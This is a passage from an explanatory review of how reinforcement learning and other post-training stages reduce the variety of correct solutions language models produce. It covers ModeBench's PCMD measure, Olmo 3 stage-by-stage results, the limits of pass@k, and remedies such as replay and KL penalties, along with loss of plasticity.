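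The main test used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with about three billion parameters. The researchers trained it separately in each domain with GRPO, Dr. GRPO or MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. They used five random seeds and tested each trained model on 128 new problems. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. Before this training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

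Some of this fall could result from a change in which problems enter the average, as the hospital robot's average fell when staff sent it to different places. In the main comparison, d'Aliberti and colleagues averaged each model's PCMD over the problems it answered correctly at least twice. If training lets a model solve harder problems, but with little variety, its average PCMD can fall even if its solutions haven't become less varied on any problem.

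A follow-up test largely removes this worry for two of the domains, Graph and PantryPlan. The researchers sampled 64 new answers per problem and compared models only on problems for which both had at least two correct answers. Dr. GRPO lowered PCMD in both domains for all three model sizes and all five seeds.

They also tested seven large models available in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Averaged over the domains and levels where all seven could be compared, their PCMD ranged from 0.14 to 0.32, equivalent to 1.2 to 1.5 equally common modes. At the third level of Graph, GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem had the same mode. Some much weaker models had higher PCMD.

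This doesn't show that reinforcement learning narrowed the large models, since the researchers had no earlier versions to compare them with. Prompt wording also accounts for some of the repetition. When the researchers removed hints about how to solve the MathIR problems at the second and third levels, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.9 more modes per eight correct answers.

### Losses before reinforcement learning begins

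RLVR is often the last of several training stages. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output variety at each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models with seven billion parameters. They tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, with 16 outputs per prompt.

All the models start from a base model trained to predict text. The Think and Instruct versions then go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning comes last. The RL-Zero versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average difference in meaning between outputs, as a percentage of the base model's value.

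| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety came from imitation, but comparing only the base model with the final Think model could lead someone to blame reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think narrowed so much because its training examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from more varied sources. Comparing Think with Instruct isn't a clean test of this idea, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model.

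The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's reinforcement-learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but was much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K compared with 93% for Think.

To find out how much of the loss came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average difference in meaning among all outputs and among correct outputs only. If the first figure falls by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, half of the loss is real narrowing. The share due to real narrowing was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and between 57% and 64% on mathematics. On two programming tests, it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval.

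These percentages depend on which outputs a text model rates as similar in meaning, so they aren't comparable with PCMD. The text model may rate two correct programs as similar when they use different methods, or as different when they use the same method.

A measure based on wording would have wrongly shown an increase in variety. When Think wrote stories, the variety of its vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the researchers' scale, while the difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi Score also fell, from 6.9 to about 2.6 effective outputs. But a language model acting as judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The change helps a reader who wants one good story, but leaves a reader who wants 16 different ideas with far fewer.

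### What pass@k leaves out

Many researchers judge whether training has narrowed a model by its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This depends only on p, so a model that always uses one method can have the same pass@k as a model that uses ten.

In a small experiment reported in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, either with GRPO or by having it imitate the shortest correct answer among eight samples per problem. The GRPO model had a higher pass@1 (63% compared with 57%), and both had a pass@32 of about 97%. But the GRPO model's correct answers were less varied: the share of three-word sequences that were distinct was 15% lower.

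The result about correct answers comes from only two runs per training method, because a logging error destroyed the data from a third run. It also concerns wording, and two descriptions of the same solution can contain different three-word sequences. The experiment therefore adds little evidence about solution modes, but the formula for pass@k is enough to show that pass@k can't measure them.

Rath and colleagues also compared the trained models with their shared starting point on 100 hard problems. The model that imitated short answers did significantly worse than the starting model when it had up to four attempts. The GRPO model wasn't significantly different from the starting model at any number of attempts. If they had compared only the two trained models, GRPO would have seemed to add new ability, when it had only avoided the other model's loss.

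### Have solutions disappeared or become rare?

The best-known dispute about pass@k concerns problems that a model can no longer solve at all. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. According to a summary by Rath and colleagues, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. The pattern appeared with six reinforcement-learning algorithms.

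Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. Training raises the chance to 90% for half the problems and lowers it to 0.01% for the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of them and the trained model solves about half. The trained model would need about 6,900 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving one of the problems it seems to have lost.

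Whether such solutions have disappeared depends partly on how many attempts a user can make. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so training never removes a solution completely. But if a solution becomes so improbable that 100 attempts are unlikely to produce it, a user who can make only that many has effectively lost it. Sampling settings can remove a solution completely, since many systems exclude improbable tokens.

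Several replies in 2025 challenged the idea that RLVR only makes existing solutions more common. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued that a base model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right result by faulty reasoning. When they counted only correct answers whose reasoning another language model also judged correct, the trained models kept their advantage even when the models had many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks and reported that it solved some problems the base model had failed in every attempt. Fang Wu and colleagues found that training gave their models access to some new correct answers, but that the models generally lost access to more than they gained.

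Evidence from 2026 suggests that the outcome depends on the algorithm and the problems. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran six standard mathematics tests with 32 attempts per problem. Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on four of them and raised it slightly on the other two. The largest fall was on AMC23, a set of competition problems, from 0.875 to 0.767. MaxRL scored 0.850 on the same problems, though with only one training run. The loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found therefore looks common under RLVR but avoidable.

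Findings also differ on whether reinforcement learning lowers or raises entropy. Rath and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the entropy of individual tokens, but they cite a 2026 study by Jeonghye Kim and colleagues in which it raised token entropy in two larger models. Those models had already learned to reason by imitating other models, which may explain the difference.

### Attempts to recover lost solutions

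The simplest remedy is to take more samples. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for 512 answers to each of 480 ModeBench problems. At the third level of Python, it produced an average of 1.3 modes per problem, out of about 355 known ones. On Graph, it produced 1.7 to 2.6 modes, depending on the level. It did better on PantryPlan, with 4.9 to 6.9 modes out of about 17, and doubling the sample there from 256 to 512 still added 0.6 to 0.7 modes. A mode that never appears in 512 answers could still have a probability of up to about 0.6%.

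Raising the temperature increases the variety of correct solutions for some models. With its explicit reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.67 distinct correct solutions per problem in eight attempts at temperature 0 and 1.15 at temperature 2. Less than a third of this increase came from solving more problems at least once. Its accuracy per answer fell from 62% to 56%. Raising Kimi K3's temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced its accuracy from 97% to 21%, because most of its answers ran on until they reached the length limit.

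Changing the temperature had almost no effect on the smallest model in the ModeBench training experiments, which had half a billion parameters. After Dr. GRPO, its PCMD on Graph stayed at or below 0.021 at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Yue and colleagues had a less extreme result. According to Rath and colleagues, raising the temperature until a trained model matched the base model's entropy narrowed the gap in pass@k but did not close it.

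Karouzos and colleagues found that making the Olmo 3 Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning left variety almost unchanged. It also reduced accuracy on all six tasks with checkable answers, by between 8% and 32%. Combining different models did increase variety on ModeBench. Four answers from each of two large models contained, on average, 0.12 to 0.27 more modes than eight answers from one of them.

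More of the same training doesn't bring variety back either. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the smallest model for 12 passes through the problems instead of 8, its average PCMD rose only from 0.004 to 0.013. Further training on different data can restore more variety. When the Olmo developers fine-tuned the narrowed Think model on Instruct's broader examples, it regained a median of 40% of the variety it had lost.

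Preventing the loss may be easier than repairing it. d'Aliberti and colleagues propose replay, which stores one correct answer for each mode the model discovers, up to 16 per problem. The model then trains equally on all the stored answers to a problem, even those it now rarely produces. For the smallest model, replay raised the average PCMD after training with Dr. GRPO from 0.004 to 0.372 and also made correct answers more common. Storing only one correct answer per problem gave a PCMD of 0.218, so replaying a single past success was enough to produce more than half of the gain.

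Replay can preserve only the modes a model has found. Its benefit also depends on what counts as a mode. In the Python domain, returning 2 and returning 41 as a divisor of 82 normally count as different solutions. When the researchers treated such pairs as the same, replay's gain of 0.42 modes in eight attempts at the third level disappeared, although a gain remained with differently worded prompts.

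Another approach is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting policy. In PantryPlan, where the smallest model's solutions were already varied, a strong penalty gave a PCMD of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and the two methods had a similar chance of solving a problem in eight attempts. In MathIR, the same penalty cut that chance to 21%, compared with 82% for replay. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so that the model can still learn to stop making mistakes. In their tests, this preserved about as much variety as an ordinary penalty and allowed higher accuracy.

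d'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether extra modes are useful by withdrawing an option, such as one of the colours in Graph, after the model had answered. When the smallest model was trained with replay, a set of four of its correct answers was 20 percentage points more likely to include one that still worked than when it was trained without replay. In MathIR, where replay had added almost no variety, the difference was 0.1 points. This test is the language-model version of blocking a route on the grid. Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the benefit of the extra modes.

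### Loss of plasticity

A model that has stopped using a solution may still be able to learn it again. Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning new tasks after long training. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training networks on long series of image-recognition tasks and on reinforcement-learning problems that kept changing. With standard methods, the networks became worse at learning new tasks until they did no better than a shallow network. Resetting a small share of little-used units to random values throughout training preserved the networks' ability to learn.

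In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the version with more initial training scored over 2% lower on several tests. They concluded that long training makes a model's parameters more sensitive to later changes. The lower scores may therefore reflect damage to existing abilities as well as difficulty in learning new ones.

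*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), cited earlier for its definition of empowerment, proposes measuring plasticity in bits. It defines plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions, which reverses the direction of influence in empowerment. This definition covers any response an agent makes to what it observes, so it is broader than a network's ability to learn from new training data.

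A loss of variety can look like a loss of plasticity because both make progress stall. When the smallest ModeBench model trained on Python problems with Dr. GRPO, only 1.5% of its groups contained both correct and wrong answers. The rest gave it nothing to learn from, and four extra passes through the problems made its results worse. These results don't show that the network had become unable to learn, and the recovery in Olmo 3 suggests that a model that has lost variety can still learn from suitable examples.

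An evaluator could test for loss of plasticity by training both the narrowed model and its original checkpoint on correct solutions that the narrowed model no longer produces. The evaluator should give both models the same examples and number of training steps, then test them on new problems. Since the original checkpoint may already use these solutions more often, the evaluator should also include a task that is new to both models. If the narrowed model learns the new task as well as the original does, it has kept its plasticity, even if it has lost much of its solution variety.
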